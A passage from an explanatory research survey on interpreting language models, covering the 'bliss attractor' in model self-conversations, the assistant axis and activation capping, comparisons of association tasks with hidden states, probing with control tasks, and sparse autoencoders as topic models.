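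The end states are easier to tell apart, but their counts also depend on the definitions used. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss pattern in the first half and stayed there, although Anthropic found no bliss endings in that generation of models. The two studies used different prompts and definitions. Anthropic describes bliss endings as long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 sort stretches of conversation into six phases, and counted the last two, meditative convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss. A conversation that shrank to a few symbols might count as bliss under their definition and as an emoji exchange under Anthropic's.

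Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 don't list a self-conversation test in their tables of contents, so they don't help to settle this.

### How a small bias could grow

The most popular explanation is feedback. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the conversations to asking ChatGPT to reproduce a picture hundreds of times, with each copy made from the last. Each copy contains slight errors, and if these tend in the same direction, the people in the picture eventually become caricatures. Claude might likewise have a spiritual bias that is too slight to notice in a single answer but builds up over a long conversation.

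A simple calculation shows how quickly such a bias could compound. Suppose a message has a 1% chance of being mystical at the start, and each turn multiplies the odds by a constant k:

odds after t turns = (0.01 / 0.99) × kᵗ

| k | Chance after 7 turns | Chance after 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 2% | 15% |
| 1.2 | 3.5% | 71% |

With k = 1.2, the theme is still rare at turn 7 but dominates by turn 30. The copies of Opus 4 tended to leave at around turn 7 if they could. With k = 1.1, it is still a minority theme at turn 30. A modest change in training could therefore remove a noticeable pattern from long conversations while hardly changing single replies.

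Real conversations need not follow this formula. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes earlier work in which text fed back into a model could converge, oscillate or keep wandering, depending on the prompt and the design of the loop. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations between two models reached a point within 25 turns where each model repeated the other's last message.

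The order of events is harder to explain. Opus 4 often asks about consciousness in its very first message, so the theme doesn't need thirty turns of amplification to appear. If feedback only strengthened that theme, the philosophy should keep getting deeper. Kyle Fish, also of Anthropic, pointed out that the conversations instead move through distinct phases, from coherent discussion to manic bliss and then to calm and near silence. The simple version of the argument doesn't predict these phases, though a model with several biases could produce them, for example if profuse thanks made a farewell more likely and farewells made short messages more likely.

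### Where the bias comes from

Feedback also requires an initial tendency to amplify. Alexander suggests that training Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious made it "kind of a hippie", with an interest in meditation. Bowman and Fish likewise suspect that fine-tuning taught the models to take conversations in a warm, curious direction. Anthropic says the bliss pattern emerged without intentional training, but it could still be a side effect of training for other traits, much as rewarding playfulness produced mentions of goblins.

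If character training causes the bias, models with different training should drift toward different themes, and they often do. For the Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a researcher let various models talk to copies of themselves for 30 turns, starting from five open prompts. GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and procedures. Even when explicitly told not to, it had produced a branching decision system by turn 22.

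The same post reports tests of checkpoints of OLMo, the open model from the lighthouse study. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies repeated empty assistant phrases. After preference optimization, they wrote about more varied subjects, including programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Early in reinforcement learning they discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of five conversations had turned into quiet, meditative exchanges about listening and waiting. The released models had no single consistent theme. With only five conversations per checkpoint, the results suggest, but don't establish, that a similar style became more common late in post-training in a model other than Claude.

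Lopez-Sola and colleagues found the bliss pattern in Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash as well as in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in the earlier phases. The researchers suggest that the pattern reflects the dynamics of dialogue more than any particular model. But dialogue alone can't be enough to produce it, since the last three models had the same kind of dialogue. The pattern also doesn't require training specific to Claude. A warm assistant style common to several developers or overlapping training data would fit these results. For recent models, that data may include discussion of the bliss pattern itself.

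The change between Claude generations shows that the theme isn't a fixed result of putting two language models in conversation. The change is consistent with training creating a bias that feedback in the conversation then amplifies. It doesn't show which part of training matters, because the models also differ in pretraining data, fine-tuning and much else, as Bowman said of earlier Claude models. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the character examples and one without, would be a much better test.

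### Whether the theme is a state

A third explanation is that the conversations lead the model into a stable internal state. This would have to be a region of hidden states that many different conversations lead to, and that tends to produce text leading back to it. The state couldn't persist separately from the transcript, because the model's weights don't change during a conversation and it computes its hidden states from the text so far.

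If this explanation is right, late messages from different conversations should have similar hidden states even when their wording differs, and moving a fresh conversation's hidden states into the stable region should make the theme appear. The change between generations is weak evidence for or against either prediction, because each new model has new weights and could have a different stable region, or none.

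Similar endings are weak evidence for such a region. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that a single model produces reports of experience when a prompt keeps it attending to its own processing, and that descriptions of this condition are unusually alike across model families. So these reports don't require a second copy of the model. But the similarity is between texts, and the models may have learned similar ways to write about awareness.

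Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and report that each model's conversations with itself end in a distinct region of a "latent space". This space contains embeddings that a separate model made from the finished messages. Their main score divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But that average always equals the two spreads plus the squared distance between the centers, so the score can't fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Repeated runs that ended in similar places are better evidence of a tendency. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation as Haiku does. The conversation itself was also Haiku 4.5's most common subject in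 Anthropic's test.

### The assistant axis

Direct evidence about hidden states comes from related conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates a model's usual assistant behavior from other characters. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as reviewer, poet and ghost, with five different instructions per role.
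2. For answers that fit the role, they averaged the hidden states at a middle layer to get a vector for that role.
3. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The result, v, is the assistant axis.

A hidden state's position on the axis is its dot product with v. High values are associated with consultants and analysts, and low values with bards, hermits and ghosts.

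Lu and colleagues then tracked this position through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. It stayed in the assistant range during coding and writing help but fell during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI. Requests for the model to reflect on its own processes were among the messages that moved it furthest, and copies of Opus 4 ask each other similar questions.

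The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that the position depends mainly on what the model has just read, and less on where it was before. The two influences aren't fully separate, because each message also depends on the earlier conversation. Still, the result fits a loop through the text, where one copy's odd message leads the other to reply oddly.

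Steering experiments also causally link mystical language to distance from the assistant end. When Lu and colleagues pushed hidden states far from that end, Llama and Gemma began writing esoteric, poetic prose, while Qwen often invented a human life story. Part of this association exists before post-training, since steering two base models toward the assistant end made them less likely to complete "My job is to" with a spiritual or religious purpose.

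The bliss pattern could therefore be drift along this axis. Each copy's questions about consciousness would move the other further from the assistant end until the prose turned mystical. But Lu and colleagues didn't study Claude or conversations between copies, and mystical prose produced by strong steering might have a different cause from mystical prose that develops over thirty turns.

Anthropic has reported one closer match between text and hidden states. Mythos Preview often brings up the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and a tool that translates hidden states into words also found Nagel in them during discussions of consciousness. This supports an encoding claim about one name. For the bliss pattern, Anthropic analyzed only text, as did Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who call for tests on activations. No published experiment appears to have recorded or changed hidden states during a bliss conversation.

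The tools for one exist. Lu and colleagues prevent drift with activation capping, which changes a hidden state only when its position falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 2, a hidden state at 0.5 along v moves up to 2, while one at 3 stays at 3. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four ability tests.

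Qwen3 235B would be a good subject for the same intervention, since it reaches the bliss phases and its weights are public. If capping removed the mystical endings but left the discussion of consciousness, and capping a random direction did not have this effect, then the model's position on the axis would be part of the cause of those endings. That would support a use claim about the axis. Finding out whether the model also groups unity, gratitude and silence internally would take a separate steering test, like the one for clocks and grief.

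## Word associations compared with hidden states

Comparing text with hidden states is easier for single words than for bliss conversations, where that comparison is missing. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 17.5 million trials with 5,000 common English nouns on eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used each model's answers to estimate which nouns it treats as similar, then checked the estimates against that model's activations.

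### Two ways of asking for related words

In free association, the model receives one noun, called the cue, and lists five associated words. The prompt's example for "dog" was "bark, leash, pet, animal, cat". Schiekiera and colleagues repeated this 126 times per cue with random sampling, collecting up to 630 answers for each cue. Of the two tasks, this one is more like collecting themes, because the researcher leaves the answer open, samples many times and counts the answers.

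The forced-choice task gives the model a cue and 16 other nouns, and the model must pick the two that are "most similar or closely related" to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the remaining 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 lists, so each of those nouns was a candidate exactly once and the model made up to 626 picks per cue.

### From counts to similarities

For each model and task, the answers form a table with one row per cue and one column per response. Very common responses would make unrelated cues look alike, so Schiekiera and colleagues reweighted the counts. If "time" makes up 3% of the answers to "clock" but 1% of all answers, it is three times as common as expected and gets a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. A response that is no more common than expected gets 0. The similarity of two cues is then the cosine similarity of their rows.

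This invented example has three cues and no reweighting. In the forced-choice task, the model picks two words from "minute, bracelet, soup, garden" and two from "tower, jeweler, pocket, grocer".

| Cue | Free association | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| clock | tick, alarm, hour, wall, hands | minute, bracelet, tower, jeweler |
| watch | wrist, strap, gold, gift, dial | minute, bracelet, jeweler, pocket |
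| onion | soup, tears, layer, garlic, knife | soup, garden, grocer, pocket |

The free associations are all sensible, but no two cues share a response, so all three similarities are 0, even for "clock" and "watch". In forced choice, "clock" and "watch" share three of their four picks, which gives a similarity of 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. "Watch" and "onion" score 0.25, and "clock" and "onion" score 0. The 0.25 is noise, since the model had to pick a second word for "onion" and none of the three remaining words was a good match.

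### Representational similarity analysis

A hidden state in these models has between 3,072 and 5,120 numbers, and none of them corresponds to a column in the table of answers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing similarities between items instead of the vectors themselves. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe its use for comparing brains, computational models and behavior. Here it takes three steps:

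1. Compute the similarity of every pair of nouns from the model's answers.
2. Compute the similarity of the same pairs from the hidden states at one layer.
3. Correlate the two lists of numbers.

Suppose the hidden-state similarities are 0.6 for clock and watch, 0.1 for watch and onion, and 0.2 for clock and onion. Their correlation with the forced-choice similarities for the same pairs (0.75, 0.25 and 0) is about 0.87. Their correlation with the free-association similarities is undefined because those don't vary. The 5,000 nouns in the real study make about 12.5 million pairs, from which Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000.

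They also subtracted the average vector at each layer before computing the hidden-state similarities. A language model's hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction, which can make unrelated words look similar.

Nothing guarantees a high correlation, as the two small networks for clock and grief showed, so researchers have to measure it in real models.

### How well the answers matched

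Schiekiera and colleagues also tried three sources of similarities that didn't use the model's answers. The first two are FastText, a set of word vectors learned from web text, and BERT, a language model from 2018. The third averages the hidden-state similarities from all layers of the other seven models. The table shows each source's mean correlation with the hidden-state similarities of the model under study, and the share of a noun's nearest neighbors in the hidden states that are also its nearest neighbors in that source.

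| Source of similarities | Mean correlation | Shared among 5 nearest | Shared among 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Running all 630,000 free-association trials on a model revealed less about the overall layout of its hidden states than FastText word vectors did, even though those vectors contain no information about the model. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a model's recurring associations as a map of its concepts.

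Free association did a little better on each noun's five nearest neighbors, where it slightly outperformed FastText and nearly matched forced choice. Its answers therefore contain some information about a noun's closest neighbors but very little about how more distant nouns are arranged.

Forced choice did much better overall. Schiekiera and colleagues say that it recovers about 58% of the alignment achieved by the other models' hidden states (0.43 divided by 0.74). Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in hidden-state similarity that each source accounts for, which is roughly 18% for forced choice and 55% for the other models' hidden states. By that measure, forced choice achieves only about a third as much.

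### What the answers add about a particular model

The 0.74 also raises a doubt about the 0.43. If language models arrange common nouns in similar ways, forced choice might reveal only what they have in common. "Dog" is close to "cat" in almost any model, so we learn little about a particular model from an answer that reflects this.

To test this, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a model's hidden-state similarities from the other sources. They fitted it on pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs from the remaining 20%, so no test noun appeared during fitting. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variation the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect.

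| Sources used | R² with the average vector subtracted | R² without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| FastText, BERT and other models | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| The same plus both association tasks | 0.587 | 0.503 |
| Reported gain from forced choice | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Reported gain from free association | 0.002 | about 0 |

The paper doesn't explain two discrepancies in its reported gains. In the main analysis, forced choice alone improves the score by 0.022, but using both tasks improves it by only 0.018. That can happen when an extra predictor makes predictions for new words slightly worse. In the appendix, which repeats the analysis without subtracting the average vector, using both tasks improves the score by 0.010, more than the sum of their separate gains. One of the 32 combinations of model and prompt gained 0.159, which alone accounts for about a quarter of the average gain.

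Forced choice helped on average in both analyses, so it contains some information about the particular model. The gain was small, about 0.5 to 2 percentage points of variation, and free association added practically nothing.

Another test in the appendix seems to support the opposite conclusion, but its result could reflect differences that have little to do with how the models arrange concepts. A classifier was used to predict which of the eight models had produced a noun's similarities to 1,000 other nouns. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. However, a model that often picks the first word in a list, for example, would have noisier similarities than the others, and a classifier could learn to recognize that.

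Schiekiera and colleagues suggest using forced choice to study closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. This would work in principle, but their own results suggest it would be cheaper to start with the hidden states of other models. For the average model in the study, these predicted the model's own hidden states much better than its answers to 1.5 million questions did. It is unknown whether this would also hold for a much larger closed model.

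### Layers and prompts

A noun's hidden state depends on the surrounding text, so Schiekiera and colleagues extracted it in four ways at each layer. They averaged the noun's hidden state over 50 sentences from the web. They also extracted it from the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" and from the instructions for each of the two association tasks, leaving out the candidate list for the forced-choice task.

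The correlation with forced choice was 0.35 for the averaged sentences, 0.43 for the question about meaning and 0.46 for either set of task instructions. The prompts that focus on a single word also raised the correlation with every other source. The correlation with the other models' hidden states rose from 0.57 with averaged sentences to about 0.80, so part of the 0.74 comes from giving all the models the same short prompt.

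The match with forced choice was best about 30% of the way through the network with those three prompts, and about 72% of the way through with averaged sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes different senses and topics, which dilutes the information about the word itself. Mean correlations ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with averaged sentences to 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions.

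An encoding claim is therefore incomplete without the layer and the prompt, just as a tendency claim is incomplete without the prompt and the sampling settings. "The model groups clocks with watches" could be true at layer 10 when the model is processing the word "clock" and much less true at layer 25 in the middle of a story.

### Why forced choice did better

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to sparsity, the problem in the clock example. In free association, the 620 or so usable answers for each cue included only about 22 different words on average, while a typical model used about 18,600 different words across all cues. In forced choice, the roughly 610 usable picks for a cue were all different and came from the same 5,000 nouns. If answers were spread evenly at random, two cues would share about 74 picks in forced choice, but only one pair of cues in 38 would share any free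 associations. Real answers overlap more than that, especially for related words, but many pairs still share almost no free associations, which leaves little to compare.

One of their checks supports this explanation. They compressed the tables of answers to between 100 and 600 dimensions, which can bring together cues whose responses are related but not identical. Compression improved the match for free association but made little difference for forced choice, as expected if sparsity were the problem.

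In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) provide similar evidence from a different task. They prompted GPT-3 to list the features of 30 tools, reptiles and amphibians. The lists contained 580 different features, such as having a tail, but included only 786 of the 17,400 possible combinations of item and feature. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 with a yes-or-no question about every combination, it answered yes to 7,845, so the lists had left out most of the features it would attribute to an item. Similarities based on these answers matched human judgments much better than those based on the original lists.

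Sparsity may not be the whole explanation, because the two association tasks also use different questions. In forced choice, the model is asked which words are similar or related, which is close to what cosine similarity measures. In free association, it is asked what comes to mind, and "onion" can bring "tears" to mind even though the two aren't similar. Asking the model for an open list of *similar* words would separate the effect of the question from the effect of the candidate list.

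The gap between the tasks was widest, at about 0.3, for nouns about thought, attributes and feelings. It was only 0.10 to 0.15 for foods, plants and animals. Words for themes such as grief and loss therefore belong to the group where open answers trailed the other task most.

A researcher who can see only a model's text can learn more about how it groups subjects by asking it to compare them than by counting which ones it writes about. For example, the researcher could list 16 subjects and ask which two are closest to clocks. The answers would be weaker evidence of which subjects the model tends to write about, though.

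### A structure that changed with the task

To test whether different tasks reveal the same structure, Suresh and colleagues compared the feature lists with two other tasks using the same 30 items. One task was to choose which of two words is more similar to a third, and the other was to rate similarity from 1 to 7. The human feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians, and the human responses to the other tasks came from American online workers. Even so, the similarities from any one task accounted for 72–96% of the variation in those from another.

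GPT-3's answers were less consistent. Similarities based on its ratings accounted for less than half the variation in similarities based on its other two tasks. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may have no stable "core" of concepts and may organize its internal representations differently when the instructions change.

But most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from the ratings. Its completed feature table and its three-word comparisons agreed at 72%, which matches the lowest human figure. Its ratings also agreed poorly with human ratings of the same pairs, at 51%. GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale, so the inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that its concepts changed between tasks.

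Suresh and colleagues made a limited check of activations. Word vectors from GPT-3's hidden layers shared 66% of their variation with the completed feature table. That shows some agreement between answers and activations, but it can't show whether the hidden states reorganized between tasks. To test that, they would have needed to record activations during each task and compare them.

Answers can also be a poor guide because a model is bad at answering. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 small and mid-sized open models on 2,539 questions of the form "Which of A and B is closer in meaning to C?", each with a human majority answer. For each question, the study took the word whose hidden state was closer to that of C as the model's internal choice. It also asked the instruction-tuned models directly.

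| Model | Agreement with people, hidden states at best layer | Agreement with people, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |

The smallest model's hidden states were as close to human judgment as those of the largest, but its written answers were no better than guessing, which would give about 50%, even though only 4% of them were invalid. Someone who studied only the answers would have concluded that the model lacked a structure that its hidden states contained. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates the hidden states' score. Equal scores also don't mean that a model's answers and hidden states are right about the same questions, because each could be wrong about a different fifth of them.

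### Object dimensions from odd-one-out judgments

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) drew the most ambitious inference from constrained answers. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of three objects at a time, gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 pictures instead, and asked each model which object was the odd one out. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets drawn from 1,854 objects.

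The triplet method comes from research on people. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that three objects are more informative than two because the third supplies a context. "Tomato" goes with "milk" if the third object is a table, since tomato and milk are both food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Millions of random triplets supply many such contexts.

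An algorithm then gives each object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them near zero. It models the probability that objects i and j are the most similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, as

p(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, and tomato is (2, 0), milk and wine are both (1, 2), and table is (0, 0). With tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a dot product of 2 and the other two pairs have 0, so table is the odd one out with a probability of about 79%. With tomato, milk and wine, milk and wine have a dot product of 5 and the other two pairs have 2, so tomato is the odd one out with a probability of about 91%. The algorithm adjusts the weights until they predict the model's choices as well as possible.

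Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model and labeled them with terms such as "animal-related" and "food-related". The dimensions predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's choices on new triplets and 63.4% of Gemini's. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because the models answered inconsistently, no prediction could exceed about 65% for ChatGPT-3.5 or 74% for Gemini. The number of dimensions was partly a choice, as it is in a topic model. Predictions stopped improving at around 60 dimensions, and Du and colleagues chose 66 to match an earlier study of people. They also chose the labels after looking at the objects with the highest weights.

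The dimensions are therefore a good compact description of the models' choices. Du and colleagues go further and call them the models' "mental representations", but they couldn't compare them with activations because both models are closed. They ran a smaller check on two open models, using 48 objects. Similarities based on odd-one-out choices correlated at 0.55 with hidden-state similarities in Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.38 with image features in Qwen2-VL 7B. The second correlation may be lower because the features came from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, before its language layers.

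Qwen2-VL's choices were also much closer to human judgments (0.70) than its image features were (0.42). Its later layers must have contributed something that the image features didn't show, so dimensions inferred from choices can't be assumed to exist in any one layer.

Researchers who have access to a model's activations can apply the same algorithm to them directly. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* does this for an image-recognition network. It computes 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, so the resulting dimensions describe that layer rather than a model's answers to questions.

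Some researchers study a model's answers rather than its hidden states even when the model is open. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 three-word comparisons from each of 77 open models and did not use their activations. They argue that there is no general way to identify which part of a model holds its knowledge of meaning, and that giving people and models the same test is fairer. This is a reasonable way to compare models with people, but the resulting map does not describe hidden states. The differences between layers in Schiekiera and colleagues' study show how much such a description would depend on the layer chosen.

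### From correlation to cause

Schiekiera and colleagues point out that their analyses are correlational. A match between answers and hidden states supports the claim that the hidden states encode the associations, but not that the model uses this information to produce its answers. They propose changing or removing particular activations and checking whether the pattern of associations shifts as predicted.

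The closest existing experiment is *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), by Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues. It uses 46 round objects, including balls, fruit and vegetables, that vary independently in size and kind. Three open models mostly judged similarity by kind when the prompt didn't specify either property. Asking for size in the prompt shifted their judgments toward size, so the structure inferred from the same model depended on the question.

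The researchers also kept the question neutral and changed the model's activations, for example by adding the average difference between hidden states for contrasting prompts. This was less effective than a plain instruction. The experiment tested how well steering could make a model attend to size or kind, not whether the model uses the similarities already present in its hidden states. That could be tested directly, as with clocks and grief, by removing what "clock" and "watch" have in common at one layer and checking whether the two words then share fewer picks in forced choice while "onion" and "garlic" share as many as before.

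## Reading topics from hidden states with probes and sparse autoencoders

Schiekiera and colleagues compared a model's answers with its hidden states one noun at a time. Topic models and embedding clustering find themes in whole documents, so testing whether a language model encodes those themes requires a different experiment. Researchers can use a probe to search the hidden states for topics that a topic model has already found. They can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find candidate topics without starting from a list.

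### Why predicting words might require topics

*Deep de Finetti* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect topics in the hidden states. The argument builds on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti:

1. Ignore word order, as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) does. Every ordering of the same words then has the same probability, a property called exchangeability.
2. By de Finetti's theorem, an endless exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one produced by drawing a hidden quantity θ once and then drawing each word independently given θ. In LDA, θ is the document's topic proportions.
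3. The best prediction of the next word therefore averages over the possible values of θ, weighting each by its probability given the words so far:

   p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) × p(θ | words so far) dθ

4. Training rewards accurate next-word predictions. A model that predicted such text perfectly would match the predictions of one that inferred θ, so its hidden states should contain information about the topic proportions.

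Suppose that half of all documents are entirely about workshops and half entirely about mourning, and that "clock" has a probability of 0.04 in the first kind and 0.001 in the second. Before the first word, the best prediction for "clock" is 0.0205. If the first word is "clock", there is a 98% chance that the document is about workshops, and the best prediction for another "clock" rises to 0.039. A model that inferred nothing about the topic from the first word would still predict 0.0205, which is less accurate.

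Because the theorem concerns only predictions, we need experiments to learn how a network stores the topic proportions and whether a simple probe could read them.

### What the probes recovered

*Deep de Finetti* describes tests on synthetic documents with known topic proportions and on two real collections, 20 Newsgroups (posts from online discussion groups) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). Nobody knows the true proportions for real documents, so the targets were proportions estimated by LDA. One LDA topic had "storm", "hurricane" and "winds" among its top words.

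The probes used hidden states from seven pretrained models. With 20 topics, the best probes chose the same main topic as LDA for 62.9% of the newsgroup posts and 88.5% of the Wikipedia articles. Probes on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights reached 27.3% and 58.1%. Random weights still give different words different vectors, and LDA's topics depend only on which words a document contains, so part of the score comes from the text itself. The pretrained models' higher scores suggest that training makes topics easier to read, although some of these models also differed from GPT-2 in size and design.

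Real text isn't exchangeable. A story can open in a workshop and end at a funeral, and the word that follows "the clockmaker wound the" depends much more on the last few words than on the overall topic. *Deep de Finetti* treats exchangeability as a reasonable starting assumption for topics but not for grammar. A follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, extends the theory to other kinds of sequence and again recovers LDA's topic mixtures from synthetic and natural text.

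These results support a claim about what the hidden states encode, but only for the set of topics the probe was trained on. If the hidden states preserve most of the information about a document's words, a probe could probably recover either a set of 20 topics or a set of 50, even if clocks and grief share a topic in only one set. Success with both would show that both sets can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model itself groups clocks with grief.

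### Control tasks

A probe's score also depends on how much the probe itself can learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the input. They measured this ability with control tasks. In the real task, a probe assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a fixed random tag, so "clock" might always be tagged as a verb and "watch" as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing the assignments. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

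| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large network could have memorized almost any assignment. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

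*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because they give each word one fixed tag, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. They therefore reward pure memorization and hardly resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, which contradicted the study's other results. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags always comes from the probe alone.

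A control can instead target a specific shortcut that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their counterparts with shuffled labels. For a topic probe, the obvious shortcut to control for is relying on vocabulary.

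Even a selective probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In an extreme case, a probe can read the main topic of most Wikipedia articles from the hidden states of the untrained GPT-2, but the model's next-word predictions are useless, so the topics aren't helping it predict anything.

### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

The features an SAE learns depend on its training objective. An encoder turns a hidden state h into feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective, which training minimizes on average over many hidden states:

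‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Some newer designs have no penalty and instead keep only the strongest features. TopK, for example, keeps the k strongest for each hidden state.

The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to merge concepts that the model stores separately. Suppose a model stores clocks along the direction (1, 0) and grief along (0, 1), and a passage about both has the hidden state (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each concept reconstructs this state with two strengths of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) needs one strength of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If clocks and grief often occur together in the SAE's training text, training favors the combined feature. A researcher might then label it "time and loss" and wrongly conclude that the model has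 such a concept.

### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, show that this resemblance to topic modeling is more than an analogy. They adapt LDA's imaginary writing procedure to produce a document's embedding D instead of its words. The new procedure still draws topic proportions, but then draws many small contributions, each a step in the direction of one topic. The embedding is the sum of these contributions plus noise.

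The derivation assumes that the contributions are numerous and small, that each topic has a fixed direction, and that the strengths of different topics are independent. With suitable prior distributions, the most probable explanation of an embedding is then the one that minimizes

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β × Σ aₖ

Here the columns of W are the topic directions, aₖ is the total strength of topic k, σ² is the amount of noise and β sets the penalty. This is the SAE objective in different symbols. On this view a feature is a theme that contributes to a text, and Girrbach and Akata suggest this may make single features poorly suited to steering.

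SAE features don't come with word lists, so Girrbach and Akata add them afterwards. They keep the SAE fixed and fit a word distribution to each feature, so that a document's active features predict its words. K-means then merges the 3,072 features into as many topics as the user wants.

The resulting topics can differ from LDA's even when the word lists look alike. The invented sentence "By morning the roof was in the next field and the pier had gone" describes storm damage without using "storm", "hurricane" or "winds" from the weather topic, so LDA is unlikely to assign it to that topic. LDA is more likely to assign "A storm of complaints about parking fees" to weather, because it contains "storm". An embedding model represents each sentence as a whole, so a weather feature could be active for the first sentence and inactive for the second. The feature's word list might still begin with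 "storm" and "hurricane", because most documents about bad weather use those words.

Girrbach and Akata compared their SAE topics with those of eight neural topic models on five text collections, using a language model as the judge in the word intrusion test. With 50 topics, the judge found the intruder 54% of the time for the SAE topics and 45% for the next-best method. With 500 topics, it found the intruder 40% and 32% of the time, respectively. The comparison did not include LDA itself or BERTopic.

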